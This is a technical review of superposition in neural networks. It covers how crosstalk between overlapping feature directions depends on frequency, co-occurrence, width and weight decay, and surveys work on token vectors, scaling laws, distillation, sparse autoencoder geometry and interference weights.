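A(p) is 0.0208 for the frequent features and 0.0062 for the rare ones, so the same amount of noise does about 3.3 times as much damage to a frequent feature. When the shares hᵢ must add up to m, the sum of A(pᵢ)/hᵢ is smallest if hᵢ is proportional to √A(pᵢ). This gives each frequent feature 0.129 of a dimension and each rare one 0.071, instead of 0.1 each.

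| Arrangement | Average loss per feature, in thousandths |
|---|---|
| Equal shares, one bias for all features | 0.83 |
| Equal shares, a separate bias for each group | 0.81 |
| Unequal shares, a separate bias for each group | 0.74 |

Separate biases help because a negative bias reduces the signal only when a feature is active. The best cut-off is therefore higher for the rare features (about 2.6 standard deviations of noise) than for the frequent ones (about 2.2).

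The last row of the table overstates how much the loss can fall, because overlaps are mutual. If frequent features all reduce their overlaps, the mix of frequent and rare sources in the crosstalk they receive must change. If we weight each squared overlap by the frequency of the feature that causes the crosstalk, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind the Welch bound gives a minimum of about 0.78 for this example. The loss can therefore fall by about 6%, not 11%. Arrangements with equal shares can come very close to this minimum if frequent features overlap less with one another.

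Guo and colleagues estimated the effect of small differences in frequency by expanding the loss around the solution for equal frequencies. They predicted that a more frequent feature has a larger share, a less negative bias and a shorter direction. The direction can be shorter because a less negative bias removes less signal, so there is less to make up for. They also predicted that the loss falls in proportion to the sum of squared deviations from the average firing probability.

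The trained models changed in the predicted directions, but by less than predicted. Guo and colleagues had expected the expansion to be inaccurate because their most frequent feature fired about five times as often as average. The relation between shares and overlaps was more accurate. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the variance of each feature's overlaps agreed with (1/hᵢ − 1)/(n − 1) across all features.

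Their result for lengths is the opposite of that of Liu and colleagues, who found that frequent features had longer directions. The two sets of experiments used different weight decay, numbers of active features and frequency distributions, so it is unclear why the results differ.

Unequal frequencies also raise the width needed to store every feature, because storing a rare feature reduces the loss only slightly and is worthwhile only if it adds very little crosstalk. Guo and colleagues found a clear transition to full storage only for power-law exponents up to about 1. At an exponent of 2, feature lengths varied continuously with rank, and the features no longer separated into stored and discarded groups.

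### The variance with covariances

For features that do not fire independently, the crosstalk variance needs an extra term. With fixed directions, the crosstalk on feature i is C = Σⱼ≠ᵢ ρⱼxⱼ, where ρⱼ is the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ. Its variance is

Var(C) = Σⱼ ρⱼ² Var(xⱼ) + Σⱼ≠ₗ ρⱼρₗ Cov(xⱼ, xₗ).

The first sum is the variance for independent features. The second runs over pairs of other features and is zero if they are uncorrelated.

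The second sum becomes large and positive only if features that fire together also tend to have overlaps of the same sign with feature i. If the directions are random and unrelated to the data, ρⱼρₗ is as likely to be positive as negative, so the sum averages to zero over draws of the directions, though individual features may still have more or less noise than average.

This happens when the directions of those features are themselves aligned. Suppose k features are active, with independent values, and the average overlap between their directions is a. The squared length of the activation vector then averages

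k E[v²] + k(k − 1) a E[v]².

The second term counts the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of active features. Now read a feature that is not active and whose direction is random and unrelated to the group. The crosstalk variance is the squared length of the activation divided by m:

Var(C) = (k/m) × (E[v²] + (k − 1) a E[v]²).

If a is zero, the variance grows in proportion to k. If a is positive and stays fixed as k grows, the second term eventually dominates and the variance grows as k². The table shows this for 1,000 dimensions and values uniform on [0, 2].

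| Active features, k | a = 0 | a = 0.01 | a = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| 50 | 0.067 | 0.091 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 6.2 |

At a = 0.15, the pair term exceeds the other term once about ten features are active. Raising the number of active features, k, from 50 to 200 then multiplies the variance by 14, instead of the 4 it would be without the pair term.

This kind of growth occurs only when features are both active together and aligned. Suppose the 10,000 features form 200 groups of 50, with an overlap of 0.15 within each group and none on average between groups. If features fire independently, two active features belong to the same group about one time in 200, so the average overlap among active features is below 0.001 and the noise variance rises by only about 3%. If all 50 features of one group fire together, the average overlap is 0.15 and the variance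 rises more than sixfold.

Inactive features whose directions are close to the group are affected even more. If feature i has an overlap of 0.15 with each of 50 active features, its crosstalk averages 50 × 0.15 = 7.5, compared with an average signal of 1. A bias that removed this crosstalk would also remove the feature's own signal on inputs where its neighbours are inactive.

Alignment can also reduce the noise, because the active directions partly cancel when a is slightly negative. When a is at its lowest possible value, −1/(k − 1), the variance on an unrelated feature falls to kσ_v²/m. For 50 active features in the running example, this variance is 0.017, a quarter of the value for random directions.

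### When crosstalk helps

The variance of the crosstalk is the whole error only if feature i's direction has length 1. If its length is s, the signal is s²xᵢ and the expected squared error, after a bias removes the mean, is

(1 − s²)² Var(xᵢ) + Var(C) − 2(1 − s²) Cov(xᵢ, C).

When s is below 1, the readout lacks part of the signal. If crosstalk tends to be high when the feature is active, it can supply the missing part, and the last term lowers the error.

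The simplest case of features occurring together is two features that always have the same value. If their vectors point in the same direction and each has length 1/√2, each readout gets half of its value from its own feature and half from crosstalk, so the reconstruction is perfect. Guo and colleagues note that if all features always fire together with the same value, one dimension is enough to reconstruct every input.

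Prieto and colleagues give the general result for a tied linear autoencoder. If the covariance matrix of the features has rank m or less, the inputs vary along at most m independent patterns. The best weights project onto those patterns, and the crosstalk on feature i is exactly (1 − s²)xᵢ once the average values are removed. Shi and colleagues also note that such a covariance can confine the data to a part of the space that a linear readout can recover. The usual limit, that a linear readout recovers at most m/n of the variance, applies to independent features of equal variance.

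The covariance of real text has a higher rank, but a limited number of patterns account for much of the variation. Prieto and colleagues studied this case by training the toy autoencoder on about 1.6 million passages from Wikipedia, each made of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Each feature represented one of the 10,000 most frequent words other than common function words, and its value was 1 if the word appeared in the passage and 0 otherwise. These data preserve the correlations of real text, and the true features are still known.

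Their clearest example is "Beatles", a word whose useful readout comes mostly from the words that occur with it. When "Beatles" was the only active feature, the model reconstructed almost nothing. On real passages, it explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames. In 81% of the validation passages that contained "Beatles", the model reconstructed the word better with the other words present than alone.

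"Christmas" is an intermediate case, in which the model uses helpful crosstalk and filters out harmful crosstalk on the same feature. When the word appeared alone, its readout was about 0.2, and words such as "December" brought it closer to the correct value of 1. When related words appeared without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU usually prevented a false detection. The crosstalk from all twelve months together nearly cancelled out.

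When Prieto and colleagues plotted the two main axes of variation among their feature directions, the months also formed a circle in calendar order. This matches the data, where January occurs more often with December and February than with August. Random placement would not produce this order. A linear decoder explained 98% of the variance of the month features, even though no two months had perpendicular directions.

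### Layer size and weight decay

The amount of helpful crosstalk depends on the layer's width. At 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clear clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names, but the clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions. A narrow layer has little room for each word separately, so it mostly stores patterns that many words share.

A smaller experiment shows the change more plainly. It used 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder with a ReLU copied this circle, as a linear autoencoder would. From six to ten dimensions, it arranged the features in opposite pairs, which rely on the ReLU. With 12 dimensions, it gave every feature its own axis.

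In the text models, different groups of words changed from an ordered arrangement to a nearly perpendicular one at different widths. The months were already close to perpendicular at a width where Roman numerals were still ordered. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the months being more common and therefore receiving more space.

Weight decay, which penalises the total squared length of the feature directions, brought the clusters back at 800 dimensions. Recovering n features separately requires directions with lengths near 1, for a total squared length of about n, while projecting onto m shared patterns requires a total of only m. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the first total is about ten times the second.

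The same penalty explains why weight decay had a different effect in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. Independent features have no shared patterns, so a model with a total squared length of about m does best by storing m features and discarding the rest. With correlated features, the model can use the same total for patterns that help reconstruct many features at once.

Words can form clusters even when the model has not stored each one accurately. Prieto and colleagues found clusters even among words for which the model explained less than 30% of the variance. A rare medical term may have a direction near those of other medical terms because the model can infer the topic, although it cannot recover the specific term.

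One way to measure how many words depend on the ReLU is to test whether a linear decoder can explain at least half of each word's variance. In one model with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words met this threshold while overlapping with others. Another 4,073 words met it only with a nonlinear decoder. Most of the words that this model stored well therefore still needed the ReLU to filter interference, because helpful crosstalk was not enough.

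These models are much simpler than language models, and Prieto and colleagues have no complete theory of when each mechanism dominates. But they found similar clusters and circles with a second collection of web text and in a two-layer transformer trained to report which words had already appeared.

### Combining correlated image features

Crosstalk between related features can also matter in steering, where researchers add feature directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, studied combinations of features in Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that processes images and text. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for a layer with 4,096 dimensions. The images came from CLEVR, a dataset of simple objects that differ in shape, colour, material and size.

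Zhou selected about 500 features that matched these properties, such as "red" and "cylinder". Features in the same category, or ones that often occurred together, had overlaps of about 0.15 in absolute value. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016, and the largest overlap between any two of 500 such directions would be only about 0.07.

Zhou then added increasing numbers of these directions together and measured how strongly the sum activated other features. Zhou counted a combination as failed when this unwanted activity exceeded a tenth of the length of the added vector, and reports that failure began with slightly fewer directions than when the directions were random. This fits the variance formula if the overlaps are mostly positive, because aligned directions add up to a longer vector.

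However, the evidence for earlier failure is weak. The random baseline is a theoretical curve, not a measurement with random directions, and Zhou does not give the size of the shift. The threshold formula, as printed, also has no solution at the experiment's load of 8. The overlaps are better evidence that the learned directions differ from random ones.

Overlaps between the directions a sparse autoencoder learns may partly come from the autoencoder itself. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that a sparse autoencoder limited to too few active features mixes correlated features together, whether their true directions are perpendicular or overlap slightly. Two learned directions can therefore overlap more than the features they are supposed to represent.

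### When is independent noise a good approximation?

If the feature values and directions are known, one can check the approximation directly by comparing the full variance of the crosstalk with the part that ignores covariances:

[Σⱼ,ₗ ρⱼρₗ Cov(xⱼ, xₗ)] / [Σⱼ ρⱼ² Var(xⱼ)].

The sum in the numerator includes the terms with j = l. A ratio near 1 means that co-occurrence has little effect on the size of the noise. The crosstalk must also be nearly uncorrelated with the feature's own value, because otherwise it carries information that the noise model ignores. Independent features meet both conditions even when their frequencies differ, provided that the variance for each feature is computed from the individual firing probabilities. If a few very frequent features cause most of the crosstalk, its distribution may still be far from normal.

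For 50 active features in the running example, the extra variance on an unrelated feature stays below 10% if the average overlap among the active directions is below about 0.0027. This is less than a tenth of the typical size of a single random overlap. Small alignments that are hard to notice in any one pair can therefore matter when many related features fire together. The independent-noise model is more reliable for inputs whose active features come from many unrelated groups than for a passage in which most of them concern the same topic.

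## Do feature directions in language models overlap like random ones?

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers measure substitutes for their directions. Some use the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens, since any open model's published weights include them. Others use the directions that sparse autoencoders learn from activations. In both cases most overlaps are small, as they would be for random directions, but autoencoder directions also form clusters that random placement would not produce.

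### Output-token vectors

The last step of a language model multiplies the activation vector by a matrix called the language-model head, which has one row per token. Each token's score is the projection of the activation onto that token's row. If the tokens are the features and the rows are their directions, the head is a tied readout.

Liu and colleagues used this comparison, which they call naive, to look for superposition in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Because each model has far more tokens than dimensions and no token's vector has zero length, they conclude that the models are in strong superposition, the regime in which every feature of their toy models had a direction. This test is lenient because two tokens can both pass with long vectors that point almost the same way.

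They then scaled every row to length 1 and calculated the overlap of every pair. The mean squared overlap was roughly 1/m across the models, but they did not fit a line to the data, which were noisy.

Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, as Liu and colleagues point out. For 50,000 tokens in 1,000 dimensions, the Welch bound is only 2% lower, so the result is compatible with both random placement and the best possible one. It does count against an arrangement in which the vectors crowd into a small part of the space. When n is much larger than m, the mean squared overlap is about 1/D, where

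D = n²/Σλ²

is the effective number of dimensions that the directions occupy, and the λ are the eigenvalues of their Gram matrix. If the token vectors of every model effectively occupied 100 dimensions, the mean squared overlap would stay near 0.01 however wide the model was.

An average over all pairs also hides small groups of similar directions. If each of 50,000 tokens has ten neighbours at an overlap of 0.5, these add only 0.00005 to the mean squared overlap, or 5% of the 0.001 expected for random directions in 1,000 dimensions.

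### From overlaps to loss

A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token. Liu and colleagues connect this loss to the overlaps in four steps:

1. Suppose the final activation points exactly along the correct token's vector, so the earlier layers have made no error.
2. Every other token still gets a score proportional to its overlap with the correct one, which changes the probabilities.
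3. If the overlaps are small, one can expand the loss in powers of them. The first-order terms add up to a number that depends on which tokens can follow the same text, not on the width. The second-order terms are proportional to the squared overlaps.
4. If the squared overlaps average 1/m, this part of the loss falls as 1/m.

To compare this with real models, they measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

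loss = C/m^a + constant,

with one C and one exponent a for all models and a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. They also derived an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study how loss depends on size.

The argument also implies a size for the effect. Suppose all token vectors have the same length and random directions, and let s be the correct token's score. The loss is then about

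ln(1 + n exp(−s + s²/(2m))).

For large m, the part of the loss that depends on width is c/m, where c is s²/2 times the total probability of the wrong tokens. A higher score s raises the first factor but lowers the second, so with 50,000 tokens c cannot exceed about 36. Fits to real models give a c of about 400 to 500. In this idealised setting, overlaps between token vectors account for only about a tenth of the loss that depends on width. Crosstalk between features in earlier layers might account for some of the rest, but measurements of the head are not evidence for that. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the head but do not identify what makes the whole network's loss fall.

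Wider models usually have more layers too, so a fit with only one exponent cannot separate the benefit of width from that of depth. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52, whereas it would grow roughly as the square if the depth stayed the same. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that model designers have balanced width and depth so that both contribute similar amounts to the loss.

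### Separating width from depth

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fitted width and depth separately. Their position paper argues that the exponents are the same for all current language models and that only the coefficients differ. The proposed formula is

loss = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀,

where τ is the training time weighted by the learning rate, ℓ is the number of layers, and L₀ is the uncertainty that no model can remove. The c_m/m term is the part they attribute to superposition.

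| | Pythia | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the width and depth terms | 6 models | 235 training runs |
| Width coefficient c_m | 539 ± 52 | 381 ± 8 |
| Depth coefficient c_ℓ | 7.3 ± 1.1 | 3.0 ± 0.2 |
| Loss from width at m = 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

For Pythia, Liu and Gore estimated the loss each model would reach with unlimited training, then fitted three numbers to the estimates for the six largest models. They call this evidence for the width and depth terms less conclusive because the models cover a limited range of sizes. The Chinchilla runs cover more combinations of width and depth. When Liu and Gore let the exponents vary in the fit to these runs, they got 0.87 ± 0.06 for width and 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth.

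The exponent for width therefore stays near 1 when depth has its own term. Both this estimate and the earlier 0.91 are about two standard errors below 1, so the agreement with the theory is approximate.

The fits don't measure overlaps, and a loss that falls as 1/m could have another cause. In many other theories of scaling, a model learns common skills or facts before rare ones, and its loss follows a power law because their frequencies do. The exponent then depends on the data, so a value near 1 would be a coincidence. Liu and Gore argue that these theories may apply early in training, when the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens.

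The coefficient c_m could provide a stronger test. In the noise theory, it depends on how many features are active and how their frequencies vary, so changing the training data should change it by a predictable amount. Liu and Gore call for measuring the coefficients under such controlled changes, and Shi and colleagues propose testing whether interference predicts the change in loss.

### A critical width for distilled models?

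The toy autoencoder stores all its features only above a critical width. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, applied this idea to distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger "teacher". They assume that a student narrower than k ln(n/k) keeps the teacher's most important features and drops the rest, which leaves a loss that training cannot remove.

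Their teacher was Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions. To estimate n and k, they trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 directions on three of its layers. In layer 12, 28,665 of the directions were in use and about 218 were active at a time, which gives a critical width of 1,065. The other two layers gave 1,147 and 1,186.

They then trained five students with the same number of layers as the teacher. The table gives the students' final losses in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. The last column is the loss predicted from the lost features, multiplied by a constant that Sarkar and Deka fitted to the results.

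| Student width | Features lost, in theory | Final loss per token | Excess over the widest student | Predicted excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25,219 | 1.320 | 0.734 | 0.713 |
| 256 | 21,773 | 1.008 | 0.422 | 0.359 |
| 512 | 14,881 | 0.733 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| 768 | 7,989 | 0.652 | 0.066 | 0.014 |
| 1,024 | 1,097 | 0.586 | 0 | 0.001 |

Narrower students did worse, as predicted, but all five were below the estimated critical width, so the experiment does not show whether anything changes at that width. The theory fits the five points closely (R² = 0.993), but a smooth power law in the width, with no critical value, fits them slightly better (R² = 0.998).

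The widest student has the same architecture as the teacher, so it could in principle copy the teacher exactly, yet its loss levelled off at 0.586. Sarkar and Deka attribute this loss to the architecture and assume that it is the same at every width. Incomplete training is a more likely explanation, because the students were trained on about 490 million tokens and the teacher on almost 300 billion. If short training also raises the loss of narrow students, but by a different amount, the excess losses in the table do not come from lost features alone.

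The critical width also depends heavily on the autoencoder, because its sparsity penalty affects how many directions are active. With half as many active directions, the estimate for layer 12 would fall to about 610, and two of the five students would be wider than that. For layer 8, Sarkar and Deka's table lists 235 active directions, but their description of the training gives about 7,400, which would imply a critical width above 10,000.

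Sarkar and Deka also trained simple classifiers to detect six broad properties, such as French or legal text, from the activations. The classifiers worked almost as well on the narrowest student's activations as on the teacher's. Sarkar and Deka infer that the students lose thousands of fine-grained features and keep broad concepts, but they have not checked which individual features disappear.

### Directions found by sparse autoencoders

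Token vectors describe only the model's output. Sparse autoencoders learn the best available estimates of feature directions in the intermediate layers.

Feature directions differ most clearly from random ones in how close their nearest neighbours are. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examined autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2,304 dimensions. Among 16,000 random directions in that many dimensions, a typical direction's closest neighbour has an overlap of about 0.08. The learned directions had much closer neighbours. Very few were near-duplicates, although in some autoencoders between 10 and 100 directions had a neighbour with an overlap above 0.97.

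The eigenvalues of autoencoder directions also differ from those of random directions. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that in Gemma-2-2B they follow a power law, which is steepest in the middle layers. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the largest nonzero eigenvalue for 16,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would be only about five times the smallest, and the spectrum would cut off sharply at both ends. An uneven spectrum raises the mean squared overlap and therefore the average crosstalk.

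Li, Michaud and colleagues also tested whether features that fire together have similar directions. They recorded which of about 16,000 features were active in the same 256-token stretches of 50,000 documents, and grouped the features by how often they occurred together. One group fired mostly on code and mathematics. They then grouped the features again, using only the overlaps between their directions. The two groupings agreed more than expected by chance, by 954 standard deviations. With so many features, this number shows that the relationship is real but doesn't measure its strength.

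Crosstalk grows fastest when features are both active together and aligned. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a study of how models represent informal language, shows that overlap depends heavily on which features are compared. Among 1,000 autoencoder features picked at random, the average overlap was 0.0007 in one layer and 0.0014 in another. If 50 such features were active with values uniform on [0, 2], an average overlap of 0.0014 would raise the noise variance on an unrelated feature by about 5%. The informal-language features shared by several languages formed a much denser cluster, so the independent-noise formula would be less reliable for a text that activates many of them.

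Image models show similar clusters. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reported that many directions for the image classifier Inception-v1 have almost identical neighbours. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) compared an autoencoder's directions for the vision model DINO with random vectors. Most pairs of directions overlapped only weakly, but some directions formed tight clusters and others were nearly opposite. Random vectors therefore came closer to an arrangement that keeps all overlaps small. In DINO, however, the overlaps depended only weakly on which features were active together.

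### How much of this geometry comes from the autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder can produce directions with small overlaps even if the model's own features overlap more. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compared standard autoencoders with one based on matching pursuit, a method that selects directions one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before selecting the next. Overlaps in the standard autoencoders were sharply concentrated around zero, but those in the matching-pursuit version were spread more widely, and many were larger. The paper's explanation is that standard autoencoders favour nearly perpendicular directions, while matching pursuit can handle correlated ones.

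*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) found that the average size of the overlaps between autoencoder features falls as a model's dimension grows, as it would for random directions. But the average also depended on how many features the autoencoder could use at once.

Some of the randomness may come from initialization, because an autoencoder's directions usually start as random vectors. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a training run in which the loss stopped improving early, while the directions were still close to their starting points. The paper then tested autoencoders whose directions had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These autoencoders still performed well, even though a random vector in a high-dimensional space is almost never that close to any particular feature.

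This restriction can hide real structure. A direction that has an overlap of 0.8 with its random starting vector is 0.8 times that vector plus 0.6 times a learned unit vector perpendicular to it. If the learned vectors of two such directions have an overlap of 0.5, the full directions have an overlap of only 0.6² × 0.5 = 0.18, apart from small random terms. Autoencoder directions that look random are therefore weak evidence that a model's features are randomly placed.

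Clusters are harder to attribute to a random start, but they may not consist of separate features. An autoencoder can use many similar directions to cover one feature that varies in several dimensions, such as a position on a curve. *Sparse but Wrong* showed that an autoencoder can also mix features that tend to occur together.

Calculating crosstalk requires knowing both a feature's direction and when the feature is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that an autoencoder can learn a correct direction but almost never use it, because the encoder that determines which features are active has separate weights. Guo and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders to test more of their predictions in language models, but have not done so.

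### Interference weights

Overlaps also make it harder to trace how a network computes its output. Researchers often describe a computation as connections from features in one layer to features in a later one. They measure a connection's strength by multiplying the first feature's direction by the weights between the layers and projecting the result onto the vector that reads the second feature. If directions overlap, this strength is usually nonzero, even when the two features are unrelated.

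Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, use the term "interference weights" for connections that exist only because of such overlaps. Their note, from the AI company Anthropic, is informal, and they ask readers to have low confidence in its claims.

In the simplest case, the toy autoencoder, the task is to copy every feature, so each feature should connect only to itself. The model's connections are the entries of WᵀW. The diagonal entries are the real connections, and the rest are interference weights. If the feature directions have length 1, the interference weights are the overlaps between them.

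The running example has 10,000 real connections of strength 1 and almost 100 million interference weights, typically about 0.03 in size. A cut-off could easily separate the two. But a useful connection of strength 0.1 would be hard to find, because each feature has about 15 interference weights larger than that.

Olah and colleagues trained two toy autoencoders with 100 features in 20 dimensions, starting from different random weights. The real connections were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other, as random overlaps would be. Anthropic had earlier found a similar pattern in the connections between features and output tokens in two small language models. For a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text, real and interference weights covered the same range of sizes.

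They stopped training these toy models early because the results then looked more like those from language models. In fully trained toy models, the interference weights were less random, and when features were very rare, none of the weights exceeded a certain size. In another experiment, the features formed two sets that were never active together. Interference weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were large and negative.

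Olah and colleagues offer two definitions that could separate real connections from interference. Under the first, interference weights are the connections that disappear when every feature is given its own dimension and training continues. Under the second, real connections are those that increase the loss when removed one at a time. Applying either definition to a large model takes too much computation, because even ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections, and Anthropic already works with tens of millions of features.

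Methods that need less computation rank connections by their size, their average effect or how often they have an effect. Olah and colleagues tested these methods on a toy model. They found it more promising to judge the methods by how much of the useful effect on the loss they preserve than by how many real connections they find. By that measure, missing a few unimportant connections matters little.

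Interference weights are less of a problem when researchers trace a single input. If 50 features are active in each of two layers, researchers have at most 2,500 connections to consider, instead of 100 million. This is largely why Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which trace a model's response to one input. A description that covers all inputs must include every feature, and Olah and colleagues suggest that interference weights may be the main obstacle to such a description.

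Interference weights that researchers leave out of their description of a network still affect its output. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think researchers studying a model's alignment can probably ignore these weights, but say they are not fully convinced.
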